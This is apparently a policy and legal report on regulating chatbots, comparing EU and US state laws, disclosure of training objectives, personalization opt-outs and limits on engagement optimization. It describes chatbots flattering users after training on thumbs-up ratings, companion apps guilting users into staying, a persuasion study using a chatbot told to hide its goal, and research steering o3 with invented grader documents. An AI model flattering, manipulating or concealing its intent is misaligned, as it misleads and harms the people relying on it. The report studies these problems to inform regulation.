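Observing a chatbot's behaviour is not enough to fill these gaps. If a chatbot praises a flawed business plan, the cause might be thumbs-up feedback, a grading rubric that rewards supportiveness, a stored profile of the user or a tendency from earlier training. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the developer's records of which signals it used, how it weighted them and which test results it based the launch decision on.

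## Which chatbots the laws cover

OpenAI added a thumbs-up reward to the training of GPT-4o, a general assistant. A law covering only products sold for companionship would not have applied to GPT-4o, even if it had banned flattery outright. A statute's definition of the services it covers therefore determines which training objectives it can regulate. EU platform law classifies services mainly by how they handle information, while the newer US state laws classify chatbots by what they can do or how they communicate.

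### ChatGPT as a search engine

Under the DSA, an online platform is a service that stores information at its users' request and disseminates it to the public. An online search engine lets users search, in principle, all websites. A recommender system is an automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to users or to decide its order or prominence.

A private chat does not make a service an online platform, because nobody publishes the replies. A companion service that lets users publish characters for others to talk to is probably a platform with respect to those characters, but conversations with them stay private. The definition of a recommender system fits a chatbot's choice of which news articles to cite, but not the replies it writes.

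On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brought it under the DSA's strictest rules (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, well above the threshold for a very large service.

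Many more people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and the legal status of those conversations is unsettled. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the risks of related systems, whether or not they count as recommender systems.

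If the chat function qualifies, OpenAI would have to consider whether training on user approval harms people who confide in ChatGPT. If it does not, the assessment would focus on how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even then regulators could examine the model's design, because the design affects the information that search users receive. In 2023 they had argued for classifying ChatGPT as a search engine, and the Commission later agreed. Their wider reading has not yet been tested in the Commission's supervision of OpenAI.

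As a designated search engine, ChatGPT must follow the articles on risk assessment, mitigation, audits and data access, but not Articles 27 and 28, which apply only to online platforms. None of these articles covers a small companion app with no public sharing.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, applies to chatbots whether or not they host or search anything. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reports that until late 2025, regulators treated companion chatbots as low-risk, with only basic transparency duties under the Act's Article 50. But Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain kinds of manipulation by any AI system.

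The ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if they meet three conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A parallel ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

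A chatbot that deceived a user into giving up necessary medication could meet these conditions. A companion that makes a user feel guilty about logging off, as De Freitas and colleagues found some apps doing, is manipulative, but a regulator would struggle to prove that another ten minutes of chat caused significant harm. Sycophancy can emerge from training without anyone intending it, so lawyers could argue over whether it is a "purposeful" technique. Article 5 does not limit engagement optimization itself.

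### Three kinds of state definition

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Most of these laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions.

California's SB 243 covers a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the text in *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025). The definition depends on what the system can do, so a company cannot avoid it by marketing a chatbot as a work tool. Adam's Law, which California's governor signed on September 10, 2026, uses the same definition but imposes much heavier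 duties, most of which begin in July 2027.

The capability test leaves companies unsure whether the laws cover general assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that coverage may depend on subjective judgements, such as whether repeated interactions amount to a "sustained" relationship. A general assistant that remembers past conversations and talks about a user's breakup is probably covered. One that starts afresh each time is less clearly covered, although the statute requires only that a system be able to sustain a relationship, not that it do so with a given user.

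Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader definitions that do not depend on whether a bot meets social needs. Tobey and colleagues summarize them as covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the official summary of that state's act, adds that the system must be open to the general public and must "primarily" simulate conversation. Because of the word "primarily", developers of coding or image tools could argue that chat is only a means of operating their product.

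New York's S9051B covers the widest range of chatbots. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press, 2026). The statute, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This definition includes nearly every modern chatbot because it doesn't require companionship or human-like features.

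New York also has an older law, in force since November 2025, with a much narrower definition. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. It protects users of all ages, whereas S9051B restricts what chatbots may do with minors.

### Exemptions

Legislators have exempted ordinary tools from these definitions. SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance. It exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual content. It also exempts stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses in users. Adam's Law adds exemptions for colleges that offer a chatbot only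 in educational settings and for employers that offer one only for work.

S9051B exempts customer service bots and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". It also exempts systems that businesses use internally, which don't have to meet that condition. The word "unable" makes the condition hard to meet, because many specialized tools run on general models that users can often steer off the assigned subject. Read literally, the condition would also deny the exemption to a coding tool that gives a distressed user the number of a crisis line.

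The wording of the two laws can therefore lead to opposite results for the same product. A coding assistant that is able to discuss poetry can stay exempt in California as long as people use it only for technical work, but New York's law covers it because it has that ability.

### Lobbying over scope

The Business Council, a New York employers' group, strongly opposed the definition in an earlier version of the state's bill. Its memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, listed tools that the definition would cover, including homework tutors, language-learning apps, coding assistants and voice assistants. The group objected in particular that the bill had no exemption for education, and predicted that it would effectively ban minors from useful technology.

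Legislators renamed the earlier version's "advanced chatbots" category but kept the key wording of its definition. The final exemptions cover some of the group's examples, such as workplace software and shopping bots that only handle shopping. None is specific to education, so the complaint about tutors still applies. The law prohibits listed features rather than chatbots, so a company can still offer minors a tutor without those features, and the prediction of an effective ban goes too far. The tutor's responses might need careful rewording, though, because one listed feature is output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion. The Business Council pointed out that this could include "I think you did a great job on that answer."

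In other states, the main argument was over chatbots built into larger products. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared similar bills from Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could have covered popular chatbots from Meta and Google. Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

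Critics told Transformer that technology companies were supplying legislators with ready-made text. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said it had seen no model bill and that Google had simply been consistent in its requests. The shared wording suggests coordination but does not show who wrote the exemption. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role.

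Colorado's legislators later narrowed their version. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, adopted in committee on May 5, exempted a chatbot inside another application only if the chatbot was not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. Features of social media platforms could not qualify. A chatbot inside Instagram would remain covered, while a help feature inside a spreadsheet program could be exempt.

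California had seen a similar fight in 2025, when SB 243 competed with a stricter bill, AB 1064. Lima-Strong (2025) described a "lobbying blitz" over the two bills in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared such broad prohibitions could amount to a total ban. He signed SB 243, whose lighter duties made a wide definition of companion chatbots easier for companies to accept.

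### Five products compared

The table applies the definitions to five typical products. "Yes" means the law covers the product, not that the product breaks it. For Colorado, the table combines the enacted definition with exemptions from the Senate committee's amendment and from the April House version of the bill, which exempted many business tools and device assistants. The Senate amended the bill again on May 8, so the Colorado entries that depend on exemptions are provisional.

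| Product | DSA | SB 243 and Adam's Law | Colorado | S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Web search, yes; chat, unsettled | Probably, if it can sustain a relationship | Probably | Yes |
| Romance companion | Only publicly shared characters, probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding assistant | Probably not, unless it searches the web | No, if people use it only for technical or similar work | Probably not | Yes, unless it cannot discuss anything else |
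| Stand-alone voice assistant | Probably not, unless it searches the web | No, if it neither sustains a relationship nor tends to stir emotions | Probably not, if it cannot produce sexual content | Yes, if it uses generative AI |
| Chatbot inside a social app | The app, yes; the chatbot, probably as part of a very large platform's risk assessment | Yes, if it can meet social needs | Yes | Yes |

The romance companion is the easiest chatbot to fit under the American laws and among the hardest to fit under the DSA, which legislators wrote for services that spread information to the public. An older voice assistant that sets timers and plays music from fixed commands is outside S9051B because it generates nothing. It comes within S9051B once the manufacturer upgrades it with a generative model, and it may lose its exemption in California if it starts to remember its owner and chat about the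 owner's day.

### The cost of drawing the line

Narrow definitions miss assistants that people use as companions. Fraser and colleagues note that this use is growing, and that users often start with practical tasks and form an attachment later. They list the death of Adam Raine, who had talked extensively with ChatGPT while in acute distress. They caution that such cases do not prove that chatbots generally cause these outcomes, but the cases do show that products not sold as companions can also pose serious risks. New York's older law could exclude an assistant that never asks about feelings unprompted, no matter how much its users confide in it.

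Broad definitions apply companion rules to ordinary tools, and the cost to their makers depends on the rule. A ban on simulated romance costs the maker of a coding assistant almost nothing, because the product doesn't need that feature. An annual risk assessment or independent audit costs money even if the product poses no risk. Broad definitions are therefore easier to justify for bans on specific behaviour than for assessment and audit requirements.

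S9051B mostly follows this logic, since it requires a company to check users' ages only if its chatbot has one of the listed features. But those features include flattery and personal opinions "at any point" in an interaction. To avoid age checks, the maker of a coding assistant would have to ensure that the assistant never praises a programmer too warmly or says which of two libraries it prefers, which is hard to do with any tool built on a general model.

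## Disclosing training objectives and letting users turn personalization off

A law can require a developer to publish what it trained a chatbot to do, or to let users decline some of it, without restricting what the chatbot does. The DSA applies both approaches to large feeds, with Article 27 covering disclosure and Article 38 requiring an option that does not rely on profiling.

### What platforms disclose under Article 27

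Article 27 requires a platform to name the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees and to give the reasons for their relative importance. It does not require the platform to offer any settings. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) points out that a platform has to make its settings easy to reach only if it has some.

The DSA does not define "main parameter", a term that *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) criticized while the law was still a draft. A real recommender system has hundreds of interacting components that engineers keep adjusting, even without counting the millions or billions of numbers that a neural network learns, which lawmakers probably did not mean.

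Platforms and their auditors have since interpreted the term "main parameters" differently, according to *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the first audits of three platforms. Instagram's audit treated the most important predictions about a user's behaviour, and the data behind each one, as the main parameters. YouTube says it has more than 80 billion parameters, which it sorts into 12 groups such as watch history and likes.

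| Platform | Signals disclosed | User controls disclosed | Auditor's verdict on Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 442, across ten recommender systems | 55 | Complies (EY) |
| TikTok | 170 | 22 | Does not comply on user options (KPMG) |
| YouTube | 12 groups | A matching control for each group | Complies (EY) |

Neither Instagram nor TikTok explains how much each signal counts. Instagram discloses that it considers both watch time and likes, but not whether ten seconds of watching outweighs a like. Twitter revealed more about its objective with the short file of weights it published in 2023 than Instagram does with its list of 442 signals.

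The auditors' verdicts differ mainly because the auditors read the law differently. The three platforms offer similar controls, as Fabbri notes, and KPMG rejected kinds that EY had accepted. For example, KPMG rejected keyword filters on the grounds that they shrink the pool of videos without influencing the main parameters of the ranking. EY's methods also varied. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that on YouTube the firm compared recommendations before and after changing a setting, while on Facebook and Instagram it checked that a setting existed and was easy to reach.

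Cooper and Arnao found that no Article 27 disclosure describes all the relevant data or explains how the company judges whether a recommender system succeeds. Cooper directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which campaigns for fuller disclosure, but Fabbri's review of the audits also found important gaps.

### A specimen disclosure for a chatbot

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy brief *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms publish the data and weights used in ranking, the measures of long-term value to users, and the measures by which they evaluate product teams. For a chatbot, the data would include the user feedback signals used in training, and the weights would be those of the reward. A chatbot disclosure would also need to cover the tests the company uses to decide which version to release. Disclosing who pays for the service would help readers judge the company's incentives.

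Weights are harder to interpret for a chatbot, because a signal's influence also depends on how much it varies from one possible answer to the next. Suppose expert preference has a weight of 0.9 but a standard deviation of only 0.05 across answers to the same prompt. Predicted thumbs-up ratings have a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the two signals vary independently, the ratings' share of the variation in the combined score is:

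(0.1 × 0.30)² / [(0.1 × 0.30)² + (0.9 × 0.05)²] ≈ 0.31

A signal with a tenth of the weight would then account for almost a third of the variation that training acts on, so a useful disclosure would give both the signal's weight and its share of the variation.

The specimen below is for an imaginary assistant called Tern 3.

| Subject | What the company publishes | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
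| User signals | "We train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. We do not train on conversation length or return visits, or on signals we chose because they predict them." | Whether engagement enters the reward, directly or through a proxy |
| Weight | "Predicted ratings have 10% of the weight in the reward and account for 31% of the variation in scores. In Tern 2 they had no weight." | Whether user approval has gained influence since the last version |
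| Other judges | "Experts and an automated grader supply the rest. The grader's 14 criteria are public. One is 'supportive tone'." | Whether the criteria could reward agreement |
| Release | "We tested six versions and rejected any that flattered more than Tern 2. From the rest we chose the one users preferred. The decision-makers also saw 28-day retention." | Whether a bad result for flattery could stop a release, and whether retention could have influenced the choice |
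| Result | "With memory off, Tern 3 endorses false claims in 9% of our test conversations. Before training on ratings, the figure was 6%." | Whether training on ratings made the problem worse |
| Memory | "Memory is on by default. With it on, the figure is 14%." | How much a user gains by turning memory off |
| Money | "Subscriptions supply 70% of revenue and advertising 30%. Product managers' bonuses depend partly on weekly users." | Whether the company or its staff earn more when people use Tern more |

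In April 2025, a line like the one on weight would have told outsiders about GPT-4o's new thumbs-up reward before OpenAI's post-mortem did.

The line on user signals must mention proxies because a signal can stand in for engagement, as hearts partly did for retention in Meta's experiment. A company that disclosed only "heart reactions" would be truthful but would omit why it valued them.

Outsiders could check the 9% and 14% figures by running the company's test on the public model. They could not check the weights that way, though the company might show its records to an auditor in confidence. They could repeat the test on the version from before the ratings training only if the company kept it and gave them access.

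None of these lines shows whether people are better off after months of use. For feeds, the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes "holdout" experiments, in which a platform exempts a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and publishes how they compare with everyone else. A chatbot developer could do the same by leaving some users on an older model. It would have to keep that model running for a year and decide what to do if it found a safety problem that was fixed only in the newer model.

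### What AI companies publish

AI companies publish long documents about their models, but these mostly describe intended behaviour and test results. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026, describes how its models should behave, including values such as honesty and human agency. Anthropic's constitution does the same for Claude and explains the reasons. Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, so it is more closely connected to what the company rewards. But readers cannot learn from it how much weight Anthropic gives each principle, or whether users' ratings also affect the reward.

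The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how far a model can depart from such a document. When OpenAI released the update, the Model Spec already instructed models not to be sycophantic. Its readers would have learned what OpenAI wanted, but not that a new reward signal was pushing the model toward sycophancy.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, come closer to the "Result" line in the specimen. They describe tests the developer ran before release, and some cards include tests for sycophancy. They typically describe training in general terms, such as saying that the developer used human feedback, without giving weights or listing the product metrics that influenced the launch.

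In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for. In the same post, it said it paid attention to whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning suggested that ChatGPT was useful. A company can therefore truthfully say it does not optimize for time spent while still using retention to judge a product. Chai Research's tests showed that the same training can affect time spent and retention differently, so users can infer little about one from a promise about the other.

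### Telling users about a chatbot's purpose

Lawmakers have required a much simpler disclosure. Tobey and colleagues found in September 2026 that all 12 state companion laws require chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. Some states also require repeated notices in long conversations, and Washington requires providers to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human. The EU's similar rule, in Article 50 of the AI Act, took effect on August 2, 2026. A provider could display this notice on every screen without telling users anything about the chatbot's training objective.

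Just before the EU rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a notice makes people harder to persuade. The researchers recruited 1,500 British adults online and asked each about one of 60 policy issues. Each participant then exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for a position on the issue, and answered the same questions again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to use facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

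All participants used the same chatbot, but the notices varied by group. One group saw no notice. A second saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

| Notice | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
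|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label plus intent and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

Adding the intent and instructions to the label reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The label alone made almost no difference, and the study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it alone remembered it afterwards. But they learned nothing new from it, as at least 98% of every group, including the one with no label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

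Participants who saw the instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. A company that volunteers such instructions may therefore be judged more harshly than one that doesn't, which is a reason to require disclosure by law.

The results are strong evidence that a notice about identity does little when people already know they are talking to a machine. They are weaker evidence for disclosing training objectives. The notice that worked said the assistant had been instructed to push a position in that conversation and to hide it. A notice such as "Predicted ratings account for 31% of the variation in this assistant's reward" is more abstract, and a user might not connect it with a compliment from the assistant. A plainer notice, such as "We trained this assistant partly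 on what users like to hear", might work better, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test notices about training.

They also could not separate the effects of disclosing the intent, the method and the concealment, and they tested only one model with one set of instructions. They expect that people may get used to such notices. Because a company could also misreport its purpose, they conclude that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

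### Objections to disclosure

Companies can object that the weights are trade secrets. iSchools, an association of information schools, summarizes one compromise in which a platform could report which quartile a weight falls in instead of its exact value. For chatbots, zero should be a separate band, because otherwise a signal that rose from zero to 10% of the reward would stay in the lowest quartile. Even exact weights would not let a competitor copy a model without the reward models and the data behind them. Twitter published its weights in 2023 and kept operating, so a large platform can reveal this much, though this does not show whether the disclosure hurt its business.

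Another objection is that people will game whatever a company discloses, but this is a smaller problem for chatbots than for feeds. Someone who learns that a feed counts replies for more than likes can write posts that provoke replies. Authors don't compete for a place in a chatbot's answers, except when it searches the web. Organized groups of users could still try to influence training by rating certain answers up or down.

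Disclosure carries a less familiar risk for chatbots, because models learn from published text. Højmark and colleagues changed how versions of OpenAI's o3 behaved by training them on invented documents about what graders reward. A real disclosure could have a similar effect if it ended up in a later model's training data, especially if it described the grader in detail. Developers could filter such documents out. The risk justifies caution about publishing a grader's exact instructions, but it hardly applies to a statement that user ratings make up 10% of the reward.

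Companies could also game the disclosure. A developer might train a reward model to predict whether users come back, call its output a "satisfaction score", and truthfully report that it does not train on retention. A rule would therefore have to make companies trace each score to the data they used to build it.

The most common objection is that nobody reads notices. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice*, a British study, lists inattention among the barriers to using content controls, because people skim past the information to get to the feed. Fabbri makes a similar point about terms and conditions, where Article 27 requires platforms to put their disclosures. This is a good reason not to rely on ordinary users to act on a table of weights.

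But researchers, journalists and regulators do read such tables. Most people who know how much Twitter favoured replies learned it from someone who had read the code. Gamba and colleagues argue that choosing what a system optimizes is political, and that users' power over that choice depends on being able to challenge it collectively. A detailed public record would support such challenges, while a short notice in the chat window could tell users the one or two facts most likely to affect how they interpret the answers.

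### The option without profiling

Article 38 lets users choose a version without profiling, but it does not say how that version should rank posts. According to Fabbri, turning personalization off on Instagram puts posts in reverse chronological order. The Knight-Georgetown Institute would prefer a ranking based on what users in general value in the long run.

The clearest evidence about the quality of these options comes from a Dutch lawsuit. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta hid its non-profiled feed behind a logo and that users who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. Fabbri (2026) reports in *Ineffective by design* that Facebook and Instagram also went back to the profiled feed when users reopened the app or moved between its sections.

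In October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that this violated Articles 27(3) and 38, and ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to save each user's choice. EY had earlier found that the same two services complied with both articles. Meta made the changes for Dutch users in January 2026, although about 4% of them could not see the new version until at least mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

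EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, has made a similar complaint about YouTube's version. Users who switch off profiling get a blank screen and lose their watch history. YouTube's auditor had accepted controls for deleting or pausing that history as evidence of compliance with Article 38.

Reliable figures on how many people use these options are hard to find. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research that would, among other things, establish how often users switch to a version without profiling. Surveys measure what people say they want:

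| Survey | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Contesting personalized recommender systems* | 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US | About 20% would opt out of personalized recommendations |
| People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender* | 4,182 adults, polled by YouGov in spring 2024 | 61% want recommender systems based on behavioural profiling turned off |

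The wording may explain much of the gap. The YouGov poll, which a campaign group publicized, defined profiling as platforms monitoring what people read, watch and do across the internet to keep them on the platform longer. The two surveys also covered different countries.

Actual use could easily be lower than either figure. In a survey of 3,252 people in Germany, WIK's *Consumer experiences with DSA-related settings and handling problematic content* found that some did not know about certain settings, and that people often gave up partway through changing a setting if they expected the change to have far-reaching consequences. So low use would not prove that people are happy with personalization, particularly on apps that hid the alternative or kept turning personalization back on. The many Facebook and Instagram users who, according to Ambrose, preferred the algorithmic feed in 2023 may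 also have been rejecting an inferior version of the alternative.

### Why turning off memory does less

The nearest equivalents on a chatbot are turning off its memory and deleting old conversations, but these do less. A profiled feed's ranking formula combines weights with predictions about the particular user. Without profiling, the platform can no longer make those predictions. It can sort posts by date, which also removes the weights, or rank them by how people in general react to them, which keeps the weights and still favours engagement. Article 38 appears to permit this second option, so even on feeds it lets users opt out of profiling but not necessarily out of engagement optimization. In both cases, the ranking changes as soon as the user turns profiling off.

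A chatbot with memory draws its answer from π(y | x, m), where y is the answer, x is the user's message and m is the stored text about the user. Turning memory off removes m but leaves the model, π, with all its tendencies from training.

In the earlier worked example, training on thumbs-up ratings raised the rate of flattery from 17% to 66% in a chatbot with no memory, and only different training would lower the rate again.

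Stored profiles increased inappropriate agreement in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, so turning memory off should remove some of it. Turning memory off also protects privacy, which is one reason to consider having it off by default for children.

Deleting old chats has even less effect on the model. It removes material the memory feature could use and, depending on the company's policy, may keep those chats out of future training. It does not undo changes that earlier training made to the model's parameters.

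Many companies also let users keep their conversations out of training, but users who opt out still get a model trained on everyone else's reactions. Meta trained its reward model for hearts on a million examples, so one user's absence would have made almost no difference. If those who opt out are the users most wary of flattery, the remaining feedback may favour it more.

Opting out of personalization does not undo its earlier effects on feed users either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a field experiment on X that assigned active users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who saw the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after switching to the chronological one, so the algorithm's influence persisted through the accounts they followed.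 X users can at least see those accounts and unfollow them one by one, whereas a chatbot user cannot inspect or edit the model's parameters.

### A choice of models

A closer equivalent to Article 38 would let users choose a model trained differently. The full report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* expert group similarly recommends letting users of feeds choose among recommender systems, at least one of them designed for long-term value to users. A chatbot developer could offer one model trained partly on user ratings and another trained without them.

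Meta's experiment with different weights on hearts suggests that offering two versions is technically feasible. A developer could start both from the same partly trained model and separate them only in the last stage of training. It would still have to test each one for safety and pay to run both, which would be a small burden for a large developer and a heavier one for a small companion app.

A model trained without user ratings could still be sycophantic, because earlier training stages, paid annotators and automated graders can also encourage agreement. If a law defined the alternative model only by what the developer left out of training, that model might flatter users nearly as much as the original. The developer should also have to measure how often each version flatters users and publish the results next to the option to switch.

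A cheaper alternative is a "plain" mode that gives the existing model standing instructions to be candid. Instructions can make a real difference, as OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt showed. But they don't remove the trained tendency, which may return in long conversations or on subjects the instructions don't cover. A company should have to show that such a mode works before it counts as an alternative to a differently trained model.

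The Dutch case against Meta suggests that the option to turn personalization off should be easy to find and stay selected when the user opens a new chat, without disabling unrelated features such as file uploads or voice.

Even a well-designed choice would mostly help people who already want a more candid chatbot. Judging by the protests over GPT-5's cooler tone, some people who rely on a chatbot for comfort would probably choose the warmer version. Many others would never open the menu, so the company's default would affect more people than the option to change it.

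## Limits on optimizing chatbots for engagement

Many people never change a chatbot's default settings, so some lawmakers have tried to limit how far companies can design those defaults to hold users' attention. A limit can address a company's purpose (no design aimed at engagement), particular features (no rewards at unpredictable intervals) or the effect on users (no design that makes people dependent), and laws often combine the three.

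| Limit | What a regulator must prove | How a company could comply on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the company was trying to achieve | Rename the goal, for example by training on a "satisfaction score" that really predicts return visits |
| Feature | That the product has the banned feature | Replace it with an unlisted feature that does the same job |
| Effect | Actual or likely harm, and a causal link to the design | Publish a risk assessment whose measurements could not detect the harm |

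A purpose limit comes closest to regulating the training objective. Most of the evidence needed to enforce it is inside the company, in its reward signals, its criteria for releasing new versions and its targets for staff. A regulator would need access to all of these, because a company can favour retention when deciding which version to release even if it did not train for retention.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft barred providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Few companies would write down such a goal, so officials would have to infer it from more ordinary goals, such as a target for daily use. The draft also set rules for specific features, requiring companion services to let users leave easily and providers to suggest a break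 after two hours of continuous use.

Feature limits are easier to enforce, because an investigator with a test account can often see whether an app gives surprise rewards. They are also easier to get around, since a company that stops sending push notifications could have its chatbot end each evening's conversation on a cliffhanger.

A limit on effects such as dependency covers techniques that nobody has listed, but violations are the hardest to prove. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a hypothetical companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful on its own. A regulator would have to show that the child came to depend on the companion over months, and that the companion's design, rather than the child's earlier loneliness,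 caused the dependency.

### The TikTok cases

The EU has the most experience of applying such limits to a feed, and its quickest success was against a single feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points, exchangeable for gift vouchers, for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The European Commission opened a case under the DSA that month because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards within days. In August 2024, without the Commission having to prove that anyone had become addicted, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU and not to launch a substitute.

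The case against TikTok's main app has taken much longer. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender system as addictive features. Because the case rests on the DSA's duties to assess and reduce risks, the Commission also had to address the effects of these features. It preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. The Commission wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective breaks.

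In preliminary findings on November 6, 2026, the European Commission challenged how TikTok's "For You" feed ranks videos. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if that means an endless stream of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' explicit preferences. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

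The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm came from repetition. One official told reporters that they had not needed the exact algorithm. Investigators could study a chatbot in a similar way, but they would have to hold long conversations with it themselves or persuade users to share theirs.

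None of these findings against the main app is final. TikTok can still respond, and the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its annual revenue. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) notes that the case has been open since February 2024 and that the DSA lets the Commission order interim measures if users face serious harm. In July 2026 the Commission also made preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design on Instagram and Facebook.

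TikTok's 2025 risk assessment illustrates how a company can formally meet an effect-based duty without measuring effects. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how TikTok uses software to space out repeated videos on one theme. The company does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It rated the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the spacing software handles videos that break no rule, so the removal figures do not measure whether it works. TikTok also measured its user tools by how many people adopted them, not by what the tools achieved. A chatbot company could likewise count how many users saw a break reminder without checking whether anyone took a break.

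The Commission's proposal to replace viewing time with explicit preferences would need adjusting for chatbots. On a feed, the change gives less weight to impulse. But a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is an explicit preference that can also be impulsive, and OpenAI added that signal to GPT-4o before the model began flattering users. Asking users about an answer days later, when the pleasure of a compliment has faded, would do more to reduce the influence of impulse.

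Martin reports that the TikTok investigation also inspired part of the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The act would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A platform could easily comply on paper by keeping 99% of the weight on engagement and giving the other 1% to a survey.

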